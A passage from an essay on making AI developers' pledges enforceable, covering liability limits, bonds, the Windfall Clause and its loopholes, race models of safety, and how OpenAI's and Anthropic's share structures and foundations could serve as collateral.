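If legislators extended shared liability to broken pledges, and the winner refused to share its profits as promised, its defeated rivals would owe the money. The model bill would at least make the responsible developer pay, but it applies to physical harm and damage, not broken promises, so a winner that kept all its profits would owe nothing under it.

### Damages that no company can pay

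Even as a way to pay for accidents, liability is limited, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. Lawyers call a defendant that cannot pay the full damages "judgment proof". Ben Gil Friedman cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. Reti and Weil's first bonds would cover at most 0.4% of the damage from Katrina. OpenAI's valuation of $730 billion is almost six times that damage but less than 5% of the cost of the pandemic. The company would be unlikely to keep that valuation after a catastrophe on the scale of the pandemic.

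This limit weakens deterrence as well as compensation. Suppose that skipping a precaution raises the chance of a $16 trillion catastrophe by one percentage point, adding $160 billion in expected harm. A company that can pay at most $200 billion adds only $2 billion to its own expected losses by skipping it. The company will take the precaution if it costs $1 billion, so even inadequate liability does some good. But if the precaution costs $5 billion, the company will skip it, even though the public would be far better off if the company took it.

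Friedman's scheme would put other developers' wealth at stake too. The danger is that a company will take less care if its rivals share the cost, so his main safeguard is to make the responsible company use up its own money first. He would consider exceptions for a company whose collapse might be dangerous, for instance because it was close to an important advance in safety. Such a company could repay its rivals over time. He points out that the public already bears any damages that a company cannot pay. That is a good reason to prefer his scheme to current law, but even the industry's combined wealth might not cover the damage from another pandemic.

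*Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that covering catastrophic AI risks may take a mix of measures, including an insurer owned by the developers, catastrophe bonds, special liability rules and government backstops. Government money would help compensate victims, but it would not deter developers from taking risks unless the government charged them according to their risk. Ordinary insurers may cover some of the smaller losses. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout 2026) describes a growing market for AI insurance, although some insurers have begun to exclude AI risks from their policies.

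A regulator could also penalise a developer for skipping a precaution, before any disaster occurs. If inspectors were certain to notice, the bond would only have to exceed what the developer saved, so $6 billion would be enough to secure the $5 billion precaution in the example. If they had only a 50% chance of noticing, the bond would have to exceed $10 billion. A large developer could afford either sum, but not $16 trillion.

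### A bond for a pledge

A bond behind a benefit-sharing or restraint pledge should work the same way, with the developer forfeiting it for breaking the pledge, whether or not harm follows. If a developer missed a payment under a benefit-sharing pledge, the recipients could collect the bond, whereas under the Windfall Clause they would have to sue for damages. A developer could forfeit a restraint bond by, for example, carrying out a training run above an agreed size.

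The contract should also forbid the developer from insuring against forfeiture or passing the risk to investors. The developer could still use a surety, provided the surety could reclaim whatever it paid. The beneficiaries would then collect from the surety, which would pursue the winner for the money. But the surety would be wrong-way collateral if it had most of its money in companies that the winner was likely to ruin. It might also charge a very high fee or decline the business because the winner would be hard to sue.

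A mining regulator can use a forfeited bond to hire another contractor to clean up the mine. A bond can also cover a profit payment that an AI developer has missed, and the money should then go to the people who were due to receive it. If a developer breaks a pledge of restraint, no contractor can supply the restraint instead, so the size of the bond must depend on what the developer would gain from the breach. The money from that bond should go to someone who has no part in deciding whether a breach has occurred.

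The most useful part of the coal law is probably the rule that a company must add to its bond before it mines a new area. A government could similarly require a larger bond before each new data centre or large training run. If a developer refused to top up, the regulator could withhold the next permit without seizing anything, so the developer would lose something at once, unlike Iran. Regulators would have to refuse to take the developer's own promise as a stopgap, which Wyoming accepted from Alpha.

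A developer would have a reason to add to its bond only while it still needed another permit, so the government would have to set the final amount before it knew which developer would win or how much the winner could gain by breaking its pledge.

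## The Windfall Clause: a contract to share extreme profits, with nothing posted behind it

In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) proposed that AI companies sign a binding contract to give away part of any profits so large that only a transformative advance in AI could explain them. OpenAI helped fund the work. The sum a company owed would depend on what it earned, so nobody would have to guess in advance how much the winner would gain. A company would hand over nothing when it signed, so the recipients would depend on a court to make the winner pay.

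### What a signatory would owe

O'Keefe and colleagues define a windfall as an annual profit before tax of at least about 1% of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. They found no company in history that had reached 1%. Apple's profit in 2018 was about 0.06%. Their illustrative schedule works like income tax brackets. The table applies it to a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is forecast at $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

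| Slice of annual profit, as a share of world output | Rate | Profit in this slice | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| Total | | $5,000 billion | $488 billion |

The company would give away about 10% of its profit, or about a third if it earned a fifth of world output. The small payments below the windfall level have a legal purpose, since a company that has paid for years will struggle to argue that it never meant to be bound.

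The money would go to one or more "distributors", organisations that sign the contract with the company and pass the funds on. O'Keefe and colleagues favour spending it worldwide. They see this as the main advantage over a tax, because a government would spend most of the revenue on its own citizens. They leave open whether to divide the money by country or by person, and whether the public should elect some of the people in charge. Enforcement would be easier with a single distributor, which would have far more reason to sue than millions of people with small claims.

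### Why a company might sign and a court might enforce

The clause is cheap to sign while a windfall is unlikely and far away. O'Keefe and colleagues suppose that a company has a 1% chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the expected cost of that promise in 2019 was about $649 million, roughly one and a half times what the most generous corporate donor gave in 2015.

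The cost rises steeply as the windfall becomes nearer and more likely. If the same payments were five years away and the chance of owing them were 50%, the promise would cost about $1.4 trillion. Companies are therefore most willing to sign when they least expect to pay, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that signing is, if anything, evidence that a company does not expect a windfall soon.

In return, the company might win customers, recruit researchers who care about the social effects of their work, and give governments less reason to seize its profits. Similarly, the mining company Union Minière made a fortune in the Belgian Congo from uranium for the atomic bomb, and in 1946 it offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare, partly because it feared nationalisation. The governor declined because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

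Shareholders might later complain that the directors had given away their money. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the courts of Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, would judge the decision to sign by its expected cost at the time. They compare the pledge to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors valued the company at about $100 million. The options eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion, but that does not mean they were excessive pay in 2005. American courts also tend to enforce promises to charities even when the charity gave little or nothing in return.

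These arguments make it likely that the contract would be valid. They do not show that a company would obey it.

### Would the leader still want the clause?

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, by Bova, Müller and Harack, examines whether companies would want to withdraw once they knew who was ahead. It extends a race model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published in 2016. Each firm has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a firm down, so the firm with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's level of safety is the chance of avoiding a disaster, which would leave every firm with nothing.

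How hard the firms race depends on their enmity, e, which measures how much a firm minds losing to a rival. At 0 it is as happy to lose as to win, and at 1 losing is as bad as a disaster. If everyone knows everyone's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ, the leader chooses a safety level of

Δ/e, or 1 if Δ is larger than e.

Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the leader is ahead by 0.2. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If winning safely is worth 1, the leader's expected payoff is 0.4.

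Suppose the firms agree that the winner will give away a share of the prize, and every firm values a donated dollar at 70 cents, whoever donates it. The gap between winning and losing then shrinks, so the firms race less hard. In this example, the leader chooses full safety once the pledge reaches about 68% of the prize. Its expected payoff is then about 0.8, twice what it would be without the clause, because the pledge makes it much more likely that there will be a prize.

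Firms that sign before they know their capabilities have to pledge the whole prize to guarantee full safety, since the race might turn out to be very close. The leader in the example would later wish it had pledged only 68%, but the full pledge still gives it 0.7, more than the 0.4 it would get with no clause. Bova and colleagues find that the clause becomes more attractive as the race becomes more dangerous, for instance because it has more firms. They conclude that firms would have no incentive to leave mid-race.

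That claim is too strong for a leader that is far ahead. If its lead is at least as large as its enmity, it would choose full safety anyway, so the clause costs it money and gains it nothing. In a case that Bova and colleagues use as typical, with two firms, a maximum capability of 2 and enmity of 0.5, the lead is that large in 56% of random draws. With five firms, the figure is 24%. Firms with commanding leads are the most likely to want to leave, and their pledges matter most.

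The model also leaves out what happens when the payment falls due. During the race, a leader has a reason to stay in the agreement because the clause makes its rivals less desperate. After the race, the danger has passed and the winner has the money. In the example, the winner ends up with 0.7 if it pays the full pledge and 1 if it keeps everything. It will want to keep the money however dangerous the race was, unless it values donations as highly as its own profits.

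Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might be able to disrupt legal proceedings and renege, but they do not model it. They argue that firms have so much to gain from a working clause that they will look hard for ways to commit themselves. That gives a firm a good reason to want to post a hostage, but it doesn't settle what the hostage could be. If rivals expect the winner to keep everything, the clause also does nothing to make the race safer, and the leader in the example would go back to a safety level of 0.4.

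*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan 2025, revised May 2026) has the same gap. It models two players who rush to deploy a dangerous system even when the expected result is negative, much as the firms do in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. Tan shows that sharing enough of the prize through a windfall clause removes the pressure to be first. But Tan also assumes that the winner gains decisive dominance over the loser, which would let the winner refuse to share.

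### Spending a fortune to escape

The AI safety researcher Jan Leike objected in 2020 that a company with annual profits of $11 trillion could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape the clause for a single year. Under the schedule above, the company would owe about $1.7 trillion, so it would have no reason to spend more than that, but even this is far more than anyone has ever spent on a legal dispute. The clause's drafters, meanwhile, must close every loophole long before there is any windfall to pay for the work. Leike imagined them having a budget of $10 million, one millionth of his figure for the company's lawyers.

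Courts have little experience of such unequal contests. In the 1990s McDonald's reportedly spent several million dollars on a libel case against two campaigners who had about £30,000, but even that was a ratio of less than a thousand to one.

Extra money buys less and less in a lawsuit. Once a company has hired the best lawyers and examined all the evidence, another billion dollars will probably not change the judge's mind. A distributor with a claim to $488 billion could also hire good lawyers for a share of the proceeds. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the company pay the distributor's legal fees and give it access to any AI system that would be an advantage in court. These are decent answers to the fear that the company would overwhelm its opponents at trial. They are weaker against loopholes, because money spent later can't rewrite a contract signed decades earlier.

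### Moving the profits somewhere else

The simplest loophole would be to earn the windfall in a company that never signed. To close it, O'Keefe and colleagues propose binding the parent company and counting the profits of all its subsidiaries, wherever those profits are earned. A company also could not lawfully pay out its money as dividends first, because it can pay dividends only from what remains after its debts.

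The Windfall Clause proposal deals with an outright sale by counting the price as profit. Suppose an AI unit is worth $6 trillion and the clause would take two-thirds of that, leaving the shareholders $2 trillion. If the company sold the unit for $6 trillion, the clause would take two-thirds of the price and the shareholders would again have $2 trillion, so they would lose by accepting a lower price.

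This works if the buyer pays in cash and everyone knows what the unit is worth. But suppose a large shareholder believes the unit is about to produce a windfall, while outsiders think it is worth $100 billion. The shareholder could press the company to swap the unit for shares in a second company that has not signed the clause, and then distribute those shares to its own investors. The investors would still own the unit, but the signatory would never report a windfall.

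A company could also save money by splitting up, even if both halves remained bound by the clause. Two independent companies earning $2.5 trillion each would fall just below the 20% bracket in the example. Together they would owe about $45 billion, while a single company with the same total profit would owe $488 billion. To prevent this, the contract could combine the profits of companies that share most of their owners, although the shares would change hands over time.

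To undo a transfer like the one to the second company, the distributor would have to prove what the unit was worth on the day of the deal. English law lets a court reverse a transaction that a debtor made to cheat its creditors, but only if the debtor received significantly less than it gave. The court must also protect people who later acquired the property in good faith. If the sale took place years before any windfall, the company could plausibly say it had sold a promising but unproven business at the market price.

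### What an English court could award

*England & Wales & Windfalls*, a study of the clause under English law, treats the lack of good remedies as the clause's most serious weakness. If the company reports a windfall and does not pay, the distributor can sue for the missing sum. It is harder to get compensation if the company breaks the contract earlier, for instance by selling in bad faith the business unit expected to produce the windfall. Damages should put the distributor where it would have been if the company had kept its word, but a court ignores losses that it regards as remote speculation. A judge may well dismiss as speculation the claim that one business unit will soon earn more than 1% of world output.

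The distributor could instead ask the court to order the company to keep its promise. English judges may refuse if they think damages are adequate or if the distributor gave nothing in return for the promise. They will also refuse if the order would force the company to break a contract with an innocent third party, which could protect a sale the company had already agreed.

A general duty to act in good faith would not reliably fill the gap, because English courts tend to read such duties narrowly. *England & Wales & Windfalls* recommends that the contract explain its purpose, list forbidden transactions and require notice before the company transfers important intellectual property. It also advises companies to look for a more suitable governing law than England's.

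A developer could also escape the clause through competition law, though this is less likely. If developers publicly urged one another to sign, a regulator might decide that they were coordinating their business plans, which would make the contracts void. The maximum fine is 10% of worldwide turnover. For a company with $10 trillion of turnover and $5 trillion of profit, that is $1 trillion, or about two years of windfall payments, and the company might gladly pay it to be permanently free of the clause.

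Even when the sum due is beyond dispute, ordinary damages do not deter a company from refusing to pay if it has some chance of winning in court. If it owes $488 billion and has a 70% chance of losing, refusing costs it about $342 billion on average, before legal fees, which is $146 billion less than paying. To remove that gain, the company would have to pay about $697 billion if it lost, or 1.43 times the debt. The clause provides no hostage to cover the extra $209 billion.

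### The penalty rule

Courts do not always enforce a contract term that fixes in advance what a party must pay for a breach. In England, under a 2015 UK Supreme Court decision, the sum is an unenforceable penalty if it is out of all proportion to the other party's legitimate interest in having the contract performed. American law generally ties the sum more closely to the loss from the breach.

In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer (2026), who runs a compliance firm, models what multiple of the actual loss courts will enforce in contracts that guarantee human oversight of AI systems. Bauer estimates from one line of cases that English courts have allowed a multiple of nearly four, and treats American law as stopping at compensation. On those figures, an English court would accept a multiple of 1.43, but an American court would strike out the part above the actual loss, which is the part that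 makes cheating unprofitable.

Bauer calibrated these figures from legal sources rather than estimating them statistically, so they are only a rough guide. A distributor that had given little in return for the promise might also struggle to justify an extra $209 billion. English judges give some weight to what well-advised parties of similar bargaining strength have agreed. But a fixed sum for an early breach, such as a sale of the AI unit, would be particularly hard to defend, because the company could point out that the distributor would very likely never have received anything.

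The rule applies to what a company owes for breaking the contract, so lawyers can sometimes avoid it by making the extra sum part of the normal payment. The clause might set the payment at $697 billion, with a $209 billion discount for paying on time. A company that paid late would lose the discount, but the contract would not mention a penalty. A court might still look past the wording, particularly if nobody had ever expected a company to pay the full amount.

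### Attaching assets to the clause

The company could deposit the extra $209 billion in cash when it signs, but the clause would then lose the low cost that makes it attractive. If the company's capital costs it 10% a year and the deposit earns 4%, locking up $209 billion costs about $12.5 billion a year, some 19 times the $649 million that O'Keefe and colleagues calculated for the entire promise. The deposit would also secure only one annual payment. A winner that stopped paying permanently would save about $4.9 trillion at the same discount rate, and deterring it would take an extra $2.1 trillion, almost three times OpenAI's valuation of $730 billion.

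A deposit that begins only when profits become very large would be more practical. A company with $2 trillion in annual profit would still be below the windfall level in the example. If it set aside 5% of that profit, it would accumulate $209 billion in a little over two years. The company would get the money back, with interest, as long as it kept paying what it owed. The deposit would work only if profits rose gradually, as O'Keefe and colleagues expect. If a breakthrough took the company from ordinary profits to a windfall within a year, the account would be almost empty.

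The distributor could also take a mortgage over the business that is likely to produce the windfall, including its patents, data centres and model weights (the numbers that a trained AI system runs on). If the mortgage were on a public register, a buyer would normally take the business with the mortgage still attached, so the developer could no longer escape the clause by selling it. The penalty rule should not be much of an obstacle, because a secured creditor keeps only what it is owed and returns the rest.

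For the same reason, a mortgage works by raising the chance of collection, not by adding a punishment. If that chance rose from 70% to 98%, the gain from refusing to pay $488 billion would fall from $146 billion to about $10 billion. A company might well decide that $10 billion was not worth a long lawsuit and a ruined reputation.

The mortgage would face considerable practical difficulties. Banks that finance data centres will want the first claim on them. New models replace old ones within months, so the mortgage would have to cover each successor. English courts have been reluctant to treat information as property, which makes model weights hard to use as security. Until the first payment falls due there is no debt to collect, so the contract would have to forbid any sale of the business without the distributor's consent.

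O'Keefe and colleagues suggest an alternative in which the company gives the distributor bonds that convert into non-voting shares once profits pass the windfall level. The conversion would depend on the company's success, not on a breach, so the penalty rule would not apply. English courts are also more willing to order a company to hand over a unique class of shares than to order it to pay money. But under the default English rules, creating a new class of shares requires 75% of shareholder votes, so the company would have to arrange this before its investors could foresee a windfall.

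## Company shares as security: OpenAI's foundation and the pledges of Anthropic's founders

An AI company could post a fraction of its own shares as collateral for its pledges, since those shares would become enormously valuable if it won an AI race. No company could deposit enough cash today to cover what it might owe as the winner. OpenAI and Anthropic have both set aside large blocks of shares for the public good, but neither would forfeit those shares by breaking a pledge.

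### Security that grows with the winner

Suppose a company's shareholders agree to forfeit a fraction s of the company if it breaks its pledge. If the company is worth V and breaking the pledge would gain them G, they will keep it when

sV > G, or equivalently G/V < s.

Only the size of the gain relative to the company's value now matters, however large the company is. The table compares a $50 billion bond with a 20% stake, assuming that breaking the pledge would always bring a gain of 15% of the company's value.

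| Company's value | Gain from breaking the pledge | Loss with a $50 billion bond | Loss with a 20% stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $30 billion | $50 billion | $40 billion |
| $2 trillion | $300 billion | $50 billion | $400 billion |
| $20 trillion | $3 trillion | $50 billion | $4 trillion |

The bond deters only the smallest company, while the stake deters all three. But the stake works only if the holder can take it. If the chance of seizure is 70%, the expected loss is 14% of the company, which is too little to deter any of the three. Shareholders would have to put up more than about 21% to make the stake work.

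Shares would make a large difference to the Windfall Clause. The company in the earlier example owed about 10% of its profit each year and could save about $4.9 trillion by never paying. If there were a 70% chance of seizure and the court awarded no damages, a forfeit would have to be about $7 trillion to deter the company from defaulting. No company could deposit that much cash, but shares worth that much would be only about 14% of such a company's value.

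Under the clause, however, a company owes a larger proportion of its profit as that profit grows. A company that earned a fifth of world output would owe about a third of its profit, and securing that promise would take nearly half of its shares. A fixed stake therefore suits a promise to share a fixed proportion of profit.

Shares also suit promises about money better than promises of restraint. A share price reflects what investors expect to earn, and someone who could gain control over governments might not care about losing 20% of their wealth. After a catastrophic accident, the shares would lose their value just when they were needed, as a coal company's self-bond does when the company goes bankrupt. But if a company wins the AI race and refuses to share its profits, it is rich, so its shares are valuable when the holder needs them.

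A company could give the holder a warrant, which is a right to obtain shares at a set price, that could be used only after arbitrators had found a breach. The company would not have to part with any shares before then. A company with 100 shares would issue 25 more to give the holder 20% of the enlarged total. Executives who owned shares would lose a fifth of their holdings' value, as would all other shareholders, so at least some of the loss would fall on the people who decided to break the pledge.

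### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. It later needed billions of dollars for computing, so in 2019 it created a company that capped investors' profits. OpenAI (2019) announced that its first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. Someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and any return above the cap would belong to the nonprofit.

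OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors and negotiated them one by one, as *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* explains. In 2021 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the cap was in single digits. The caps resembled a Windfall Clause with a top rate of 100%, but OpenAI had posted nothing that it would lose by changing them. In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI warned that "we may update our implementation as the world changes". In 2023 The Economist reported that a rule change would raise the cap by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the investment would exceed 600 times after ten years.

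In October 2025 OpenAI abolished the caps on investors' returns and gave all its stakeholders ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

Whether this was a good exchange for the Foundation depends on how much OpenAI ends up being worth. Suppose, for illustration, that the old caps added up to $1 trillion and that investors would have collected their money first. If the company were worth $500 billion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the caps, compared with $130 billion from a 26% stake. The two arrangements would give it the same amount at about $1.35 trillion. At $10 trillion, the caps would have given the nonprofit $9 trillion, while the stake would give it $2.6 trillion. On these figures, the Foundation gained in moderate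 outcomes but gave up most of its claim in the extreme ones the caps were designed for.

A warrant restores part of that claim. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation will receive "significant additional equity" if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the amount will depend on how far the price exceeds that threshold. But the Foundation would not receive these shares until 2040, so if OpenAI gained a decisive advantage in 2030, it would have ten years to escape the obligation.

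The old cap was therefore a promise that the parties could rewrite. The nonprofit's board approved the change unanimously, with independent financial advice. Only state officials represented the public, for whose benefit the nonprofit existed. Under Delaware law, the attorney general acts for a nonprofit's beneficiaries, whom the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies in OpenAI's case as "all of humanity". OpenAI had first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business altogether, but it dropped that plan after the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened. Their intervention kept the nonprofit in control, but the cap was still removed.

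### The foundation's stake and its control

OpenAI has already transferred the 26% stake to the Foundation. The Foundation keeps the shares whether the company behaves well or badly, so they don't deter a breach. But they remove much of the need for a later promise, because the Foundation already owns part of whatever OpenAI gains. In *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), the board's chair emphasised that the nonprofit would have major resources before AGI arrives. The Foundation planned to start by committing $25 billion to health and to protecting society against AI risks.

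The Foundation's control comes from separate Class N shares, which let it appoint and remove all the company's directors. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also gives the Foundation a veto over any sale of material assets, changes to the company's mission and most new shares that carry votes for directors. A Foundation committee can stop the release of an AI system on safety grounds. Directors and executives presumably value their positions, so the power to remove them makes those positions a little like hostages.

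The people posting the security are largely the same as the people holding it, so a board that broke OpenAI's pledge would mostly have to punish itself. When the restructuring closed, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, the safety committee's chair, also sat on the company's board. One of the others was due to leave the company's board within a year.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board did try in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The board had the legal power to remove him but could not use it without risking the company.

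The Foundation's board may also give up the Class N shares. Before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, or to a charter amendment that ends its sole right to appoint directors, it must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice, which leaves time to go to court. The agreement assigns disputes to a court in San Francisco. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed OpenAI's original plan, quotes Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, as saying that "we are not shy to go into the courtroom". Both attorneys general are outside the company and don't need its approval to act, so they are more credible enforcers than its own directors. But their successors might be less interested, and OpenAI agreed to the terms while it still needed the attorneys general's consent.

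### The clause on artificial general intelligence

*OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* describes another promise about what would happen after success. Under the two companies' contract, Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology would end once OpenAI achieved AGI. The clause was meant to stop one large investor from controlling the most valuable technology OpenAI might build.

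The clause also gave each company a reason to be biased, because OpenAI would gain by declaring AGI early and Microsoft by denying it. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel would have to verify any such declaration. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft would keep access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, including models the panel had judged to be AGI. The clause still affected Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, which was to end once the panel verified AGI.

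On 27 February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft stated that the definition of AGI and the process for recognising it had not changed. On 27 April OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement, under which it would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue until 2030, up to a total limit and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison (2026) took those words to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026), this was at least the third revision of the contract since the start of 2025.

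The clause was a promise between two companies, which could rewrite it whenever they both agreed. It was never a hostage for OpenAI's good behaviour, since Microsoft stood to lose by it. If such a clause is supposed to protect the public, someone who represents the public needs the right to veto amendments.

### What Anthropic's founders promised

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give 80% of their company shares to philanthropic causes. Together they hold about 1.69 billion shares, roughly 10% of the company. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued the promised gifts at about $79.4 billion in October 2026, using the price from the latest private funding round. When Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each in November, the same gifts were worth $112 billion.

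The temptation to renege rises with the share price. At the offering price, each founder would give away an average of about $16 billion and keep $4 billion. If the price rose tenfold, each would give away $160 billion and keep $40 billion. A founder might well be happy to do that, but nothing compels any of them to. Anthropic's filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent that are not legally binding (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). American courts often enforce promises to charities, but that wording would make it very hard for a charity to sue.

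Anthropic's founders cannot sell most of their shares yet. Their lockup, a temporary ban on sales after the offering, lasts up to a year from 18 November 2026, although it may end for some of their shares after about 180 days. The absence of large gifts would therefore not yet show whether the founders will keep their pledges. But they could already sign binding agreements to transfer the shares to a charity when the lockup ends, which would give the charity a claim that the founders could not withdraw.

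### Votes that survive the gifts

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, sets out five classes of shares that separate financial rights from voting rights.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Right to a share of the company's wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but at most 49.9% in total | Yes |
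| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on most matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

A founder keeps a say over the Class F share by retaining just 2% of the Class A shares they held at the offering. According to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), each founder held about 240 million. A founder could therefore give away all but 4.8 million shares, worth about $420 million in late November, and keep the same influence. The founders' voting control ends only when fewer than three of them have been at Anthropic for 90 consecutive days.

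This separation makes the pledge easier to keep, because a founder who gives away shares does not have to give up power. For the same reason, the gifts would not restrain how the founders use their power. If they broke a pledge of restraint, they would keep their votes and any shares they still owned.

Anthropic could use the Class F share as a real hostage. Any founder who had not transferred the promised shares by a fixed date would lose their place in the group that controls the vote. If too few founders complied, Class F would lapse. Control would become more valuable as Anthropic grew, so the penalty for keeping the promised shares would grow along with the temptation to keep them. Checking compliance would require no difficult judgement, because a share register shows who owns what. The founders might object that outsiders would gain control of the company, but they could prevent that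 by giving the shares as promised.

### The trust and the benefit fund

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is more independent than the founders' company. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, and its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original design, in which the trust would choose one of five directors at first and eventually three. It now chooses four of seven, and its power has no expiry date.

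Those powers have limits. The trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). The board's nominating committee can refuse certain appointments and dismissals by the trust and refer them to a vote of employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report based on TechCrunch's coverage. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Shortly before the offering, LessWrong contributor loops (2026) noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the agreement governing the trust was not public, which makes it harder to tell how secure the trust's position is.

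The trust could replace most of the directors if Anthropic broke a pledge. That is a serious threat to the board, but it does not cover the founders' personal promises, and the trust holds no shares it could distribute to the public.

Anthropic has also put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund. They were worth about $74 billion on 23 November. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline. If the 50% steps compound, a tenfold rise would allow five additions and could bring the fund to about 15%. Enlarging the fund this way is a sensible response to a temptation that grows faster than the company, but the board can choose not to do it.

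The fund is also a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so the shares have not passed to an independent holder, whereas OpenAI's did, at least formally. Anthropic has not announced a timetable for giving the money away. Until Anthropic publishes binding rules, the fund looks more like a self-bond than collateral.

Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit arm are both public benefit corporations, which must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reports that experts think this leaves Anthropic wide freedom to decide what counts as a benefit. Delaware law also lets only shareholders sue to enforce the balance, so a person who was supposed to receive a share of AI profits could not. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

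### Stakes for governments and the public

A public fund could hold the shares instead of a foundation that the company chooses. In October 2025 Anthropic listed national wealth funds with stakes in AI among the policies governments might consider if AI disrupted the economy quickly. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund to give every citizen a share in AI-driven growth, but left open how to finance it. If such a fund held stakes in all the frontrunners, it could own part of the winning company before anyone knew which one it would be.

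The United States government has already bought into one chipmaker, Intel, which agreed in August 2025 to sell it 9.9% of the company for $8.9 billion. The money came from grants that Intel had been due to receive. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It also got a five-year warrant to buy about 240 million more shares at $20 each, which it can use only if Intel's stake in its business of making chips for other companies falls below 51%.

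The government's 9.9% stake in Intel is a transfer, but the warrant serves as a hostage because it would let the government buy more shares at a discount if Intel sold the business. The total discount would be about $1.2 billion if Intel's shares were worth $25 at the time, and about $19 billion if they were worth $100. Other shareholders would bear that loss, so the penalty for selling grows with Intel's share price. An AI developer could issue a similar warrant that became usable if it failed to pay a promised share of its profits.

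A government would be an awkward holder of the shares, however, because it also writes the safety rules, and each strict rule might lower the shares' value. A treasury that depended on an AI company's growth could become as reluctant to punish it as Wyoming was to close a working coal mine. The government might also invent a breach in order to take a larger stake. An independent fund with few votes would reduce both dangers, though it would have less power to protect its holding. A national fund would leave foreigners with nothing, the same weakness that O'Keefe and colleagues saw in a tax. An international fund could include them, but legislators would probably be much less willing to support it.

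### How a company can hollow out a stake

A company can reduce a shareholder's percentage stake by issuing new shares. Suppose a fund owns 10% of a company worth $1 trillion, with 10 billion shares at $100 each. If the company sells another 10 billion shares at $100, the fund owns 5% of a company worth $2 trillion, so it still has $100 billion. But if insiders instead buy the new shares for $1 each, the fund's holding falls to about $50 billion.

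Even the sale at a fair price weakens the shares as security. A 5% stake deters only a breach that would gain less than 5% of the company's value, and that value has doubled. Rules against selling shares too cheaply are therefore enough to protect a transfer, but collateral needs to stay a fixed percentage of the company. Anthropic protects the founders' votes this way, since new shares cannot reduce their 50.1%. Investors would resist a similar promise about money, because part of every dollar they invested would go to the holder. The OpenAI Foundation's veto over new voting shares protects its control more than it protects its 26% stake.

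A company can also reduce the value of a holder's stake without changing its percentage, by moving valuable assets elsewhere. If insiders transferred $900 billion of that $1 trillion business to another company they owned, a 10% stake would fall from $100 billion to $10 billion. The usual protections are a veto over large sales (which the OpenAI Foundation has), approval by independent directors for any deal with insiders, and a right to the same percentage of any company that takes over the business.

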